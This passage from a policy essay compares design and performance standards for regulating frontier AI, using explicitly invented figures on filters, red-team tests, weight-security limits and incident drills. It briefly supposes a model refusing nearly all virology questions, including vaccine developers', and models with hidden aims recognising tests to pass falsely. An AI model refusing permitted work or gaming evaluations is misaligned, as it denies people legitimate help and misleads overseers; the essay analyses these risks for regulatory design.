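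If the agency replaces the required filter every year, the design standard averages 5 and is the better option. If the agency replaces it every two years, the average falls to 3.75, which is still safer than the performance standard but not by enough to justify the extra cost. If the agency replaces it every five years, the average falls to 1.9, and the design standard is both more expensive and more dangerous than the performance standard. Requiring every developer to use the same filter also means that a trick that works against one developer's service will probably work against the others.

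Defenders of prescription have three replies, not all of which succeed. The best is that some safeguards work through a mechanism that engineers can confirm without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and hardware limits each server that holds them to sending out 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights through one server would then take 200 days, which gives the developer time to notice. A thief who controlled many servers could go faster, and one who bribed an employee to carry out a disk could avoid the limit altogether, so a rule would need other safeguards for those routes. But engineers can calculate how much the limit slows copying through each server. An input filter has a mechanism too, but it fails as soon as someone finds wording that it misses. Even when a mechanism is sound, engineers cannot tell from it how much of the total risk comes from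 theft.

Another reply is that inspectors can see whether a safeguard is present, so fewer developers will evade the rule. The Regulatory Review essay welcomes the 2023 draft's advice that agencies should estimate how many firms will comply instead of assuming that all will. That advice is useful here, even though the revised circular is no longer in force. Suppose a prescribed safeguard cuts the yearly probability by 4 in 10,000 and 99% of the industry complies, for an expected cut of 3.96. Suppose a performance standard would cut it by 6 in 10,000 if every pass were genuine, and that a false pass brings no reduction. With a share g of genuine passes, its expected cut is 6g. After allowing for the $150 million, the design standard wins only if

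3.96 − 6g > 1.5,

or g < 0.41. Inspection would therefore decide the matter only if most passes were false. That might be true of tests for hidden aims, which a model can recognise, but is less likely for a well-run attack on a service's safeguards.

The last reply, that an agency can correct a mistaken design standard sooner, holds only if the agency has the legal power to change its technical requirements quickly. If someone publishes a trick that defeats the required filter, the agency learns within days which safeguard failed and who uses it, whereas misleading test scores could go unnoticed for years. But to change the requirement, the agency would normally have to propose an amendment, take public comments and issue a final rule, while a developer free to choose its safeguards could replace the filter that week. Agencies also seldom plan to evaluate their rules. Montgomery and colleagues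 report that only one of 130 regulations in the review came with a reasonably complete framework for evaluating it later.

So the objection defeats a rule that prescribes everything, but it is much weaker against a rule that prescribes a few safeguards with well-understood mechanisms. Montgomery and colleagues think performance standards carry a greater risk of unintended consequences than prescriptive rules, because the agency may not know which technologies firms will use to comply. A carmaker might meet an emission limit with a device that makes the car more dangerous to its passengers. An AI developer might pass a virology test by making its model refuse nearly every question about viruses, including those from vaccine developers. The agency would have to count that loss as a cost of the performance standard.

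### A mixture, part by part

The agency can use different types of rules for different parts of the danger. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* found that regulators of pipelines and offshore oil in four countries combine narrow requirements with broader management duties, and it suggested that other regulators consider doing the same. For frontier AI, the agency can set a performance standard for a part of the danger if testers can measure it before any catastrophe, get similar results when they repeat the test, and say what a good result would be.

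**Speed of incident response** is the easiest part to measure. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese gives the example of a performance-based fire-safety rule that requires showing that everyone can leave a building within a set time. Compliance can be checked without a real fire. An AI regulator could run a similar unannounced drill, in which it reports a working attack on a developer's safeguards and the developer must block it within 24 hours. If a developer passed 29 drills out of 29, the agency could say with 95% confidence that the developer would meet the deadline at least 90% of the time. The developer could choose its own staffing, software and procedures. The standard would not work for a model whose weights are already public.

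**Resistance of safeguards to misuse.** The rule might require that skilled attackers need at least 200 hours, on average, to get help with any task on a confidential list of dangerous ones. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 600 hours of attack without a success would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the safeguards meet this requirement. Several teams could share the work. The agency should hire the teams itself, let them attack the complete service, and replace them often. Because teams differ in skill, the agency should set the requirement well above the level it needs.

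Even then, 200 hours is less protection than it seems, because a thousand people who attack at once and share what they learn put in 200 hours in 12 minutes. Fast incident response therefore matters more when many people are attacking, since it limits how long they can use a successful attack. The two standards together protect better than either alone.

**Security of model weights.** A reasonable performance standard for protection against criminals would be a test in which hired intruders have a stated budget and a month to try to steal a decoy file the size of the real weights. The test would provide little evidence of protection against a foreign intelligence agency, whose methods and patience no hired team can match. For that threat, the regulator could also require specific measures with known mechanisms, such as the limit on outgoing data and a rule that no employee can reach the weights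 alone, and let developers substitute any measure that protects equally well.

**Screening and records.** For models on a developer's own servers, the agency could require the developer to screen every conversation and keep a record of exceptions. Letting the developer decide whether to run a safeguard at all has little benefit, and an inspector can check the server logs. The developer can still choose how the screening works, as long as it passes the test of resistance.

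Hidden aims and unforeseen misuse do not meet the conditions for a performance standard. Leicht adds the loss of control over models that developers use only internally, which product rules do not cover. For all of these risks, the agency could require developers to analyse and manage them and to have outside reviewers challenge their reasoning. The evidence for such duties is limited, so the agency should not expect too much of them.

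Developers should also report successful attacks, attempted thefts and similar near misses. According to the National Academies, such data may not track major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable target, but can still help a regulator see the effects of its rules. A fixed limit on reported incidents would mostly encourage developers to report fewer of them.

This table divides the $500 million cost of the mixture among its parts, again with invented figures and a $1 trillion loss.

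| Part | Type of rule | Cost, $ million a year | Cut in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Performance standard | 20 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| Resistance to misuse | Performance standard | 180 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Security of weights | Performance standard with prescribed minimum | 150 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Screening and records | Design standard | 50 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Hidden aims, unforeseen misuse and internal use | Management-based regulation | 90 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
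| Harm itself | Penalty | 10 | 0.1 in 10,000 |

The agency should judge each part by what it adds to the others. If the resistance standard already stops most novices, another safeguard against novices will add little, however well it works alone. The whole mixture costs $100 million a year more than the limit on test results, so it must lower the yearly probability by a further 1 in 10,000 to be the better choice. It costs $50 million a year less than prescribing every safeguard, so it is the better choice unless prescribing them all lowers the yearly probability by more than a further 0.5 in 10,000. A mixture also demands more of the regulator, which needs staff who can run drills, supervise attackers and challenge a developer's risk analysis. An agency with few staff could begin with the drills and the screening checks, which are cheap and need the least judgement.

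### The justification an agency would publish

For the parts with a performance standard, the agency would be following the official preference and would mainly have to defend its tests. It would need a fuller justification wherever it prescribed a safeguard or a management duty. An outline that covers the four showings suggested by the pollution and water cases might look like this:

1. **The problem.** Developers spend too little on preventing catastrophe because most of the loss would fall on other people.
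2. **Attempts to measure.** The agency describes the result it wants, the trials it ran or studied, and the specific reason they cannot support a limit.
3. **Alternatives.** It gives low, middle and high estimates of compliance and assurance costs for each option, including no new rule.
4. **The break-even figure.** It states how much extra risk would cancel the savings from a performance standard, for several sizes of catastrophe.
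5. **The reason for departing.** It explains why the extra risk probably exceeds that figure, with evidence such as false passes in trials with planted faults.
6. **The substitute.** It describes how the prescribed safeguard works, what tests show about it, and which kinds of attack it does not stop.
7. **Equivalents and updates.** It says who may propose a different safeguard, what they must prove, and how quickly the agency will decide.
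8. **Review.** It names the data it will collect and the findings that would lead it to set a measured limit instead.

For the limit on outgoing data, the agency would explain that it cannot test resistance to a foreign intelligence service, because hired intruders cannot imitate one. The limit makes copying the weights through any one server take about 200 days. If prescribing it costs $15 million a year more than letting developers choose their own measures, then to be worthwhile it must lower the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 1.5 in 100,000 more than those measures would. The agency would explain why it thinks the danger of theft is large enough for the limit to achieve that reduction, and would accept any other measure that slows copying as much. It could not justify prescribing one particular input filter in the same way without evidence that the filter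 holds up better than the safeguards developers would choose themselves.
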